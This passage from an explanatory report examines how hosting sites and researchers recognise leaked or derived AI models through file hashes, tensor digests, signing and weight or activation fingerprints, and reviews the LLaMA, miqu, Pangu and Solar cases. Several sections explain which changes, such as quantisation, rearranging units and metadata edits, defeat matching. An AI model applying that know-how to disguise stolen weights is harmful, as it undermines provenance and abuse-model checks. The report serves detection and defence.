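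Text is a harder case. Young and colleagues say that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing and work less well on short passages. They cite *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), which gives reason to expect the vulnerability to paraphrasing to last. *Watermarks in the Sand* proves that no watermark can withstand an attacker who can judge an output's quality and make small changes that preserve it. The proof depends on both abilities, but they are modest requirements for ordinary prose.

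### Signed records of origin

A provider can also attach a record of a file's origin and edits and sign it cryptographically, so anyone can detect tampering. The main standard for this is C2PA, which Microsoft helped found. The signature covers the exact file, so the record is lost or becomes invalid when someone takes a screenshot or a website recompresses the file. A watermark or fingerprint can then help someone find the record again.

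Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft in January 2026, compared the three methods and concluded that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation" and is expensive to run at scale. They prefer a signed record linked to a watermark, but still see a use for fingerprints in manual investigations of high-risk cases.

This verdict is too harsh for hash matching as a moderation tool, because Young and colleagues wanted to tell the public with near certainty where a picture came from, and a wrong match would attach a false history to it. A moderation team can tolerate some wrong matches if a person checks each one. But the verdict is still a good reason not to treat a perceptual match as proof of a picture's origin or a user's guilt.

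Signed records work best for people who want to show where their files came from, but someone spreading an abuse image or a weapon design would rather remove the record. A missing record is not proof that a file is dangerous, since most ordinary files have none. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic pictures, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way, and since 2 December 2026 this duty has also covered generators that were on the market before August that year. The requirement should make marks more common in the outputs of companies that follow the law, but it will do much less about people who run a downloaded generator themselves, because they can often switch the marking off.

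## Can it find an exact copy of a leaked checkpoint?

Hash matching works better for leaked checkpoints than for reworded text, because many people who download leaked weights have no reason to change the file before passing it on. The main hosting sites already compute the digests needed for matching.

### The digests that hosting sites keep

Hugging Face, one of the most widely used sites for sharing AI models, identifies each large file by the SHA-256 digest of its contents. A small pointer file in the repository records the digest and the large file's location (Hugging Face, *Xet History & Overview*).

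Civitai's *Model versions* lists the codes the site records for each file: SHA-256, a second cryptographic hash called BLAKE3, a simple checksum and three short codes of the site's own. Anyone can submit a hash to find out which published model it belongs to, and a program can look up 10,000 SHA-256 hashes in one request. Hugging Face had no public search of this kind in June 2025, according to Triskel Data Deterministic AI's forum answer in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*.

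The short codes are convenient labels but weak evidence. In Civitai's example, one of them is just the first ten characters of the SHA-256 digest, or 40 bits. Among a million files, that is short enough for an accidental match to be quite likely:

```
pairs of files:      1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 5.0 × 10^11
possible codes:      2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12
expected matches:    about 0.45
```

Computing a full digest takes little time, and a site has to do it only once per upload. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that it takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights.

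### What a match proves, and what a non-match proves

A match on the full digest almost certainly means that two files are identical, unless someone has found a practical way to forge a match. Recording two unrelated hashes, as Civitai does, guards against forgery with little extra work, because a forger would have to match both.

The match has to be on the weights, because many unrelated models share the small files in a model's repository, such as the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. Even a match on the weights doesn't show who leaked them, since every exact copy has the same digest.

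We can conclude almost nothing from a non-match, because the file may contain a different model or the same model with one line of metadata edited. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) gives an example involving GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Changing one line of a GGUF file's metadata meant uploading and storing the whole multi-gigabyte file again as if it were new.

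People also convert models to a format that their software can read, split a large file into several smaller ones (shards), or quantise the weights, and each of these gives the result a new digest. For a model with eight billion weights, quantisation from 16 bits to 4 has this effect on size:

```
16 bits per weight:  8,000,000,000 × 16 / 8 = 16,000,000,000 bytes (16 GB)
 4 bits per weight:  8,000,000,000 ×  4 / 8 =  4,000,000,000 bytes  (4 GB)
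```

Converting a 16 GB checkpoint from 16-bit to 4-bit weights produces a file of about 4 GB, plus a little extra to store a scale for each small block of weights. The two files have unrelated digests, although the models will answer most questions in much the same way. Expanding the smaller file back to 16 bits doesn't restore the original digest, because rounding discarded the original values.

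A developer might try to catch quantised copies by quantising its own model and listing those digests too. Liu and Tsai (2026) show in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* why this would catch only some copies. They quantised one model on two kinds of computer, using the same release of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running and quantising models. Repeating the job on the same machine always gave the same file, but in three of the four formats they tried, the files differed between machines because the processors rounded intermediate results slightly differently.

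The difference had no visible effect on quality. Two such 4-bit versions scored 10.750 and 10.744 on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, a gap that could easily be chance. One compiler setting made the two machines produce the same result, but people who quantise models also vary the precision of different parts of the model and the sample text that guides the rounding. A developer can list only the versions it makes itself or finds in circulation, so its list can't cover every version that someone else might make.

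### LLaMA and miqu

The two best-known leaks of language models differed in exactly this respect.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The model was easy to recognise because the person who posted it said what it was and the files worked with code that Meta had published. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process.

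File hashes mostly helped users. The developers of llama.cpp published a list of SHA-256 digests so that people could check whether their LLaMA files were complete and correct. A hosting site could have used the same list to find unaltered copies.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, only in quantised form. Other users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, because it used Mistral's prompt format and its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model.

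Digests of Mistral's full-precision weights would not have matched the miqu files. A stored digest of the quantised version Mistral gave to customers would have matched only if the employee uploaded the file unchanged. Mensch mentioned the watermark but not hashes. Users soon expanded the miqu files to 16 bits and merged them with other models, which produced files with new digests.

### Hashing tensor by tensor

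A program can avoid some of these failures by hashing each of a model's tensors separately. A tensor is a table of weights that belongs to one part of the network, and the models in Liu and Tsai's main trial had between 335 and 441 of them. The program ignores the file's name, its description and the order in which the tensors are stored.

| Change to the model | Digest of the whole file | Digests of the tensors |
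|---|---|---|
| New file name | Same | Same |
| Edited description | Different | Same |
| Splitting into shards | Different | Same, if no tensor is cut in two |
| Conversion to another format | Different | Same, if the converter copies the numbers unchanged |
| Fine-tuning of some layers | Different | Same for the layers left alone |
| Fine-tuning of all layers | Different | Nearly all different |
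| Quantisation | Different | Different, except for any tensors left at their old precision |

Liu and Tsai compared files this way because llama.cpp can write the location of a file on the user's disk into the model's description. That alone would have changed the digest of the whole file.

Researchers tried to reproduce a published 4-bit version of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B from the information on its model card. On a common type of PC processor, 260 of the 335 tensors came out identical. When they also copied the published file's choice of precision for each tensor, all 335 matched. Comparing whole files would have shown only that the first attempt differed from the published version, even though more than three-quarters of its tensors were exact copies.

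Tensor digests still match only identical bytes. For an 8-bit version of the same model, 334 of the 335 tensors matched on another type of processor. The remaining one held the same numbers but did not match because they were written in different bytes.

Gan and Ghodsi built a similar option into Sentry, their system for checking models as they load. Sentry can record a digest for each layer as well as one for the whole model, so if someone fine-tunes a few layers and leaves the rest frozen, the frozen layers still link the new model to its parent. But if the leaked model was itself built on a public one, any layers it kept unchanged also appear in legitimate models built on the same public one. Only tensors unique to the leaked model can show that another model descends from it, and they need to contain trained values, since a tensor of zeros will match any other of the same size and format.

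Hugging Face already hashes pieces smaller than tensors, though it does so to save storage. Its system cuts each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores identical chunks only once, even if they come from different repositories. It chooses where to cut based on the data itself, so inserting a line changes only the chunk around it. According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, a 20 GB file contains 312,500 chunks.

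According to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, uploading software can search the whole site for only the first chunk of a file and about one in 1,024 of the others. The 16 GB model above would still have roughly 240 searchable chunks. Such a search should find a leaked model after someone had edited its description or split it into shards, but it would find little or nothing after quantisation, or after fine-tuning that changed weights throughout the file.

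### Signing, or proving that a file is genuine

Developers also use digests to let users check that a model came from them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common standard for this. The publisher lists the digest of every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and signs the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the publisher signed the list and that the files have not changed since.

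A digest without a signature gives less protection, because an intruder who replaced the model on a website could also replace the digest next to it. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But users don't necessarily check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual step.

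A thief can leave the signature off a stolen copy, just as someone can leave the signed record off a picture, so signing doesn't expose the theft. But a developer that signs its internal checkpoints has already made the list of digests that a hosting site would need to recognise them. The site could also use the signature to verify who supplied the list, but not whether the supplier owns the files on it.

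Quantisation causes the same problem here as it does for leaks. A publisher signs the full-precision weights, but many users run a quantised file made by someone else. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly and compare digests. This is partly because GGUF has no standard field for the software environment that produced a file. Some files can still be rebuilt by trial and error. Liu and Tsai rebuilt at least three exactly, using only the information the publisher had disclosed, once they ran the process on the right kind of processor.

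### Do sites block models they have removed?

Civitai says hash matching can find exact copies of models tuned to produce child sexual abuse material. According to the company's account in Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), when users report such a model and staff verify the report, Civitai removes the model and adds its hash to an internal list, which automatically blocks later uploads of the same file. A daily job also searches the models already on the site for copies.

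Civitai reported removing 258 models of this kind and preventing 380 attempts to upload one in the year after it joined Thorn's child-safety initiative in April 2024. The second number is doubtful because Thorn had already reported more than 400 prevented attempts in October 2024, and a running total should not fall. Between the two reports, Civitai said it was changing how it tracked these attempts (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*).

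Even a corrected total would count upload attempts, not people or distinct models, and would leave out altered copies that got through. Still, several hundred blocked uploads in a year suggest that people try to share these models again and that a simple list stops some of those attempts.

Invoke checks uploads against Thorn's list, which contains only models confirmed as tuned for abuse imagery, and rechecks earlier uploads when the list grows. Invoke reported no matches, but that result covers only its hosted service, because the company collects no data from the open-source version that people run themselves.

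At the time of the annual report, Civitai was not yet testing new models before hosting them to see whether they could produce abuse material, so its list depended on user reports.

Neither company's list stops someone from using a different site. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had made sexual images without consent with many such models. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that a group of users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Most of those that journalists later examined were LoRAs, small files of changes to the weights of a larger image generator.

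Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had given 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models with the SHA-256 digest of each. The group that moved the models to Hugging Face had built a website where people could find the new copy by entering a digest, an old name or an old link. The reporter used the spreadsheet to search that website. If the group uploaded the files unaltered, Hugging Face could have found every one, even under a different name, by comparing the digests in the spreadsheet with those it already held.

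Hugging Face apparently didn't do this. A spokesperson told Transformer, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report it. She did not answer when asked whether the company was looking for these models itself. After Transformer sent links to a list of models, Hugging Face removed some and left others up.

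Even after a digest match, someone would have had to judge whether each model broke Hugging Face's rules, which differed from Civitai's. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent but does not explicitly forbid models that imitate real people, and two of the files imitated Vladimir Putin.

### Copies that no site sees

LLaMA first spread between users' computers over BitTorrent, where no host was computing digests to check against a blocklist. Hosting sites also hold private repositories, and checking those raises privacy questions.

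The most damaging theft might never involve an upload. A government or company that stole a leading model could run it on its own servers for years. Even if it sold access, customers would receive only the model's answers, so the developer would have no file to hash and compare with the original.

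## How do weight fingerprints recognise a modified copy of a model?

Weight fingerprints are meant to recognise altered copies of a model that exact hashes miss, as perceptual hashes do for pictures. A program compares the fingerprints of a known model and a suspect model and reports a match if the fingerprints are similar enough.

### Why a derivative resembles its parent

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights. Two models with different random starts end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design and much of their training text. Fine-tuning starts with a trained model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the new model's weights still resemble the original's, number by number.

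Cosine similarity is the simplest measure of this resemblance. It treats a model's weights as one long list of numbers, or vector. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated vectors have a similarity near 0.

```
cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

copy changed by 5% of the size of a:       1 / √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999
unrelated vectors of 1,000,000 entries:    about 1 / √1,000,000 = 0.001
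```

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first result assumes the change is at right angles to the original vector. This is nearly true of any random change when there are so many entries. Even in the worst direction, a 5% change would leave a similarity of 0.9987.

Real models come close to these values. In *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its 16-bit parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

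Larger changes reduce the similarity only gradually. A random change as large as the original weights would leave a similarity of 0.71, and one ten times as large would leave 0.10, still a hundred times the level for unrelated vectors. Pruning preserves much of the similarity because it mostly removes small weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution, setting the smaller half to zero removes only about 7% of the sum of their squares and leaves a similarity of about √0.93, or 0.96. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three pruned copies of Meta's Llama 2 in *ATTNDIFF* and found scores between 0.956 and 0.962.

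Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models* that the direction of a model's weights hardly changes after pretraining has converged, even with further training. Training a model to move its weights away from their original direction damaged the model.

But cosine similarity works only if matching weights are in the same positions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report a similarity of 0.997 between Llama 2 and WizardMath-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reprints a figure of 0.025 from earlier work for the same pair. Neither paper explains the gap. A likely cause is that WizardMath has an extra entry in its vocabulary, which would shift every later weight in the list by a few thousand places unless the program corrects for it.

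The units inside a network have no natural order, so someone could also change the weights' positions by rearranging the units. This wouldn't change the model's answers, but the cosine similarity would fall to almost zero.

### Quantities that survive rearrangement

HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, gets around this by comparing quantities that don't depend on the order. A small example shows the principle. If two lists are rearranged in the same way, the sum of their products stays the same:

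```
(1, 2, 3) · (4, 5, 6) =  4 + 10 + 18 = 32
(3, 1, 2) · (6, 4, 5) = 18 +  4 + 10 = 32
```

HuRef combines a model's weight matrices into three sets of products that keep their values in this way, then measures the cosine similarity between two models' products. It can also turn the products into a computer-generated picture of a dog. Models with the same parent produce pictures of similar dogs, so a developer can publish the picture for comparison without revealing the weights.

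Some of the same researchers later took a different approach in *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They first match the units of one model to those of the other. For this they use the table of numbers that each model stores for its vocabulary, because the two models share many words. They then compare the matrices that control attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on earlier ones.

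For that comparison they use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which several other methods also use. CKA first measures how similar the items within each model are to one another, then checks whether the two sets of similarities agree. Rotating a model's internal coordinates leaves the CKA score unchanged, just as rotating a map leaves the distances between its towns unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM, HuRef and plain cosine similarity on the same 60 pairs of parent and derivative models and 90 pairs of unrelated models. They also included REEF, which compares internal activity instead of weights. The table gives each method's detection rate when the threshold allows a 1% false match rate, which means practically no false matches among the 90 unrelated pairs.

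| Change to the parent | Plain cosine | HuRef | REEF | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Heavy further training | 60% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Adding images, video or sound | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Expansion into several parallel sub-networks | 0% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
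| All 60 derivatives | 43% | 87% | 30% | 100% |

Each kind of change had ten derivatives, so one model accounts for ten percentage points. The heavy further training used between 500 billion and 5.5 trillion tokens, which is comparable to training a model from scratch. HuRef missed half of the derivatives trained this way, while AWM found all 60 derivatives in the test. AWM's weakest match, a model of about one billion weights pruned from Llama 3 8B, scored 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs. Every other derivative scored more than 100 standard deviations above that average.

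Ordinary fine-tuning is an easy test for weight fingerprints. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that most earlier evaluations focused on it and may have given "a false sense of safety". The AWM test is harder, but it has no separate category for quantised or merged models.

### Singular values

Another family of methods summarises each weight matrix by its singular values. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch along its main directions. They stay the same when someone reorders the rows or columns:

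```
[3  0]         [0  1]
[0  1]   and   [3  0]   both have singular values 3 and 1
```

Singular values also change little when a matrix changes little. Adding a second matrix to the first moves no singular value by more than the largest factor by which the second matrix stretches any vector.

SELF uses the first eight layers of a model. In each layer, it multiplies two of the attention matrices in two ways, then keeps the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other. Both kinds of value are factors by which a matrix stretches vectors. This gives 4,096 numbers per model. SELF then adds up the differences between two models' numbers and reports a match if the total is below 24.

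| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 0.02 |
| Meta's chat version | 0.8 |
| Copy pruned by zeroing individual weights | 3.0 |
| CodeLlama, after 500 billion more tokens | 12.7 |
| Version cut to 1.3 billion weights, before retraining | 23.3 |
| Closest of ten unrelated models | 34.5 |

The heavily cut version only just counts as a match. On a larger collection of 65 models from seven families, Zhang and colleagues report that SELF classified 99.6% of pairs correctly. They chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best result on that collection, so accuracy on new models may be somewhat lower. However, any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%. At a 1% false match rate, SELF detected 97.9% of related pairs, compared with 88.8% for HuRef and 62.7% for REEF. SELF's main failure was a merged model that contained only a small share of its parent's weights.

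*Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, describes a similar method based on products of attention matrices. In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues published a more extreme version in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, which reduces a whole model to eight numbers. They take one matrix from each layer and calculate how many directions it effectively uses. The result is 128 if the matrix's 128 largest singular values are all equal, and close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest. They then divide the layers, in order, into eight groups and average the results within each group. Two models match if their eight numbers rise and fall together.

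At 32 bits per number, this fingerprint takes 256 bits, the same as a PDQ code, so it is the closest of these methods to a perceptual hash for models. In the first test, of 29 pairs, it scored every related pair well above every unrelated one. Nine ordinary derivatives scored at least 0.97, six pruned, quantised or otherwise modified ones at least 0.91, and 14 unrelated pairs at most 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, it found 27 of 30 related pairs but wrongly matched 4 of 90 unrelated ones. At that rate, a suspect model would falsely match about four entries on a list of 100. The tests by He and colleagues did not include merging.

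The quantisation results for both methods look odd. In the SELF tests, the 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 2 were the same distance from the original to four decimal places, and so were those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In the October tests, an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower than a 4-bit copy. Rounding to four bits is much coarser, so the 4-bit copies should have been further from the original in every case. The methods may well survive quantisation, but someone should repeat these measurements. The cosine similarity of 0.998 that Bin Adil and Aamir measured is better evidence that quantised copies still resemble the original.

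### Internal activity on test inputs

An investigator can run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the numbers their layers produce, instead of their weights. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) records the activations at a chosen layer of each model and compares them using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The layers can differ in size because CKA compares which inputs each model treats as similar.

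REEF gives derivatives high scores, but it did badly in the AWM test because it often gives unrelated models high scores too. Some unrelated pairs in that test scored above 0.95. Its scores also depend heavily on the choice of text. In the SELF tests, REEF's similarity between Llama 2 and seven unrelated models was between 0.19 and 0.25 on one set of questions and between 0.59 and 0.68 on a set of film reviews.

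AttnDiff uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records the model's attention for both sentences and subtracts one record from the other. The difference shows how the model's attention shifts in response to the changed word, and this shift appears to be characteristic of a model family. AttnDiff summarises the differences by their three largest singular values and repeats this for 60 pairs of sentences on six subjects. It then measures the similarity between two models using centred kernel alignment (CKA).

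Zhang and colleagues report similarities above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored at least 0.986, even after training on 700 billion more tokens, and pruned versions scored at least 0.988. But the gap was much narrower in their largest test, which had 36 derivatives and 33 unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.25, the method matched every derivative but also eight unrelated models. At 0.90, it matched no unrelated models but missed eight derivatives. Overall, AttnDiff did only slightly better than REEF in this test.

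*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from brain imaging to find groups of units in a model that tend to be active together. It finds 64 such groups in each model, using ten passages of text, and tracks how each group's activity changes from token to token. The score is the highest correlation between any group in one model and any group in the other, and *FNF* treats anything above 0.5 as strong.

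They tested about 20 related pairs and seven unrelated ones:

- Fine-tuned models scored between 0.60 and 0.96. The lowest score came from the model with the least extra training, so the score does not measure how far a model has moved from its parent.
- Models that had lost half their weights to pruning scored between 0.50 and 0.97.
- Two models made by adding layers to Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and 0.58 against it.
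- The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.38.

FNF also gave a score of 0.54 when comparing the seven-billion-weight and three-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because the two models belong to the same family. For someone tracing a leak, it could be an error, since two models from one company may behave alike because they were trained on similar data, even if neither contains the other's weights.

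### Sampled weights and the parts of a merged model

All of these tests compare a suspect model with a parent the researchers have already chosen. A hosting site would have to compare each upload with many possible parents, and Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to do this. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and earlier research found that more than 60% of its models had no documented parent.

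The program reads only small parts of a model. It takes about half a million weights, in 32 blocks of 16,384, from each large matrix it samples, and it uses the same positions in every model of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads between 100 and 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and finishes in about two minutes on an ordinary computer. Checking all 2.9 million repositories at that speed would take one computer 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days.

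modelDNA combines four kinds of evidence: the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, some short lists of scaling values, and singular values. A statistical formula turns them into a probability. The program reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 inconclusive. If it cannot calculate one kind of evidence, it uses the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence doesn't count as a sign of either a match or a difference.

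Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 derivatives and 107 unrelated pairs. Every derivative scored at least 0.94 and matched the right parent, and the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.66. With so few unrelated pairs, the actual false match rate could still be almost 3%. They also fitted the formula on artificial models, so they advise against taking the exact probabilities too seriously. *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a more rigorous way to set the threshold. Its method calculates how probable a similarity would be if two models had started from separate random weights, given certain assumptions about their design and training.

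modelDNA failed to match SOLAR-10.7B, one of the enlarged versions of Mistral 7B that FNF recognised, because it cannot yet line up models with different numbers of layers. It also can't reliably tell a 4-bit copy from a lightly fine-tuned one, although it still identifies the parent.

Merged models are harder to judge, partly because the SELF, AttnDiff and FNF papers all tested the same one, EvoLLM-JP-7B. All three papers reported a close match between it and each of its three parent models. But those parents are all fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, so many other Mistral derivatives would probably have matched as well. The results show that the methods can recognise a merged model's family, but not that they can identify its parents.

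Bin Adil and Aamir went further and estimated how much each parent had contributed. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so the sampled weights are mixed in the same proportions. With two parents and a single weight, the calculation would be:

```
parent A: 0.20     parent B: 0.30     merged model: 0.26

share of B = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 60%
```

An estimate from one weight would be unreliable, so the program finds the proportions that best fit about half a million weights. Monarch-7B's creator published its proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the program estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the user has to supply a list of possible parents. When the researchers left out the true parent of another model, the program attributed 44% of that model to a grandparent, although it did not classify the result as a merger.

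### Fingerprints planted before release

The methods described so far use properties that a model already has, but a developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to respond in a particular way to secret prompts. *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) uses cryptography to bind each secret prompt to its response, so that the developer can later prove ownership. CTCC spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation, which makes it harder to set off by accident. EverTracer tests whether a suspect model has memorised certain texts that the developer used to train the original.

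Planting a different fingerprint in each customer's copy could show who leaked a model. Natural fingerprints can't do this because, like digests, they are the same for every exact copy. But the developer has to plant the fingerprint before the model is released or stolen. The extra training this takes may also make the model slightly worse, and heavy fine-tuning can erase the fingerprint.

### What an investigator needs access to

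HuRef, AWM, SELF, modelDNA and the October 2026 method need the model's weights. A hosting site has the weights of every model that its users upload, and comparing them takes little compute. AWM takes less than 30 seconds on a single graphics card.

With REEF, FNF and AttnDiff, the investigator has to run the suspected copy and record its internal activity. In practice, this also requires the weights and enough hardware to run the model. AttnDiff takes about five minutes for a model with seven billion weights, and larger models would take longer. Most of the models in these tests had between one and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models have now.

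An investigator who suspects that a company is selling access to a stolen model can usually see only the model's answers. Planted fingerprints that consist of prompts and responses still work, but EverTracer also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many services don't reveal.

Some methods look for natural fingerprints in a model's answers, with weaker results. Zhang and colleagues tried two of them on their 36 derivatives and 33 unrelated models. ProFlingo, which uses prompts designed to draw a particular reply from the original model, found 20 of the derivatives and wrongly matched one unrelated model. LLMmap, which compares replies to general questions, found 30 derivatives at a threshold of 0.5 but wrongly matched 12 unrelated models. Changing a model's instructions or fine-tuning it can change its answers a lot while barely changing most of its weights.

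### Models trained on another model's answers

Someone can also copy a model's abilities without copying any of its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to give similar ones. Training adjusts the student's own starting weights, which are either random or taken from a different model. Many different sets of weights can produce much the same answers, so there is no reason to expect the student's weights to resemble the teacher's. Bin Adil and Aamir say that, as a result, no method that compares weights can detect distillation.

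Two of the papers report success with distilled models, but only in recognising the weights that the distilled model started from. Both tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on answers from its own much larger model, R1. SELF gave a distance of only 3.4 between the distilled model and the Qwen model it started from, and He and colleagues found a similarity of 0.98 with a closely related Qwen model. Neither paper compared the distilled model with R1, its teacher.

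Methods based on internal activity might detect some influence from a teacher. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama 2, and its developers trained it to imitate the combined predictions of Llama 2 and two unrelated models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its weights had a cosine similarity of at most 0.02 with those of OpenLLaMA and MPT, but AttnDiff, an activity-based method, gave similarities of 0.80 and 0.79. To tell whether the training caused these high similarities, researchers would need to know how similar Llama 2 already was to those two models. REEF, for example, gave Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA a similarity of 0.95 in the AWM test, although neither derives from the other.

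Distillation also doesn't require a leak, since any customer can collect a model's answers through its normal interface. So even reliable evidence that a student model had learned from a particular teacher would not show that anyone had stolen the teacher's weights.

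## How far can a claimed match between two models be trusted?

When researchers test a weight fingerprint, they already know which models are related. In a real dispute, usually only the company that trained the suspect model knows, and it has a stake in the answer. Accusers have publicly used weight comparisons at least twice, against Huawei in July 2025 and against the South Korean company Upstage in January 2026. In one case the accuser apologised within two days, and the other case was never resolved.

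### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Four days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's openly released Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. According to the group, Huawei had expanded Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model, into a mixture of experts and trained it further, which developers call upcycling.

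In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) based the claim on how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, which gives a curve with one point per layer, and measured the correlation between two models' curves. A correlation of 1 means the curves rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

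Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four kinds of attention matrix, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Known derivatives, including a model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one, had curves very similar to their parents'.

There was other evidence too. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) noted press reports that a former Huawei employee had said Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

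Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had labelled that code properly. This could explain the copyright notice, since open-source licences commonly require reused code to keep such notices. Code can also be reused without reusing weights.

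HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that no neutral party had been able to repeat the calculations. However, *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fingerprinting methods, cites both HonestAGI's analysis and a second study as suggesting that a well-known mixture-of-experts model may derive from Qwen2.5.

The correlation of 0.927 is a good reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two unrelated curves of about 50 random points usually have a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3. Most of HonestAGI's pairs scored above 0.3, so training probably gives many models similar curves. Models within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9 against one another, although Alibaba trained them at different sizes. A similar design and training recipe might therefore produce a score close to Pangu's without any copied weights.

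Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of possible fabrication in its technical report and wrote that the model's main contributors were probably aware of their misconduct, but comparing weights can't establish what the contributors knew.

### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build a Korean foundation model, and the rules required each team to train its model from scratch. Ko pointed to the models' normalisation weights, which scale the signals inside each layer. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he reported a similarity of 96.8% in some sections.

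Upstage responded the next day with a public briefing streamed on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, DigitalToday reports. Kim argued that normalisation weights look alike in most language models and make up only about 0.0004% of Solar. He also said this showed that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, but neither his argument nor Ko's comparison of normalisation weights could show that.

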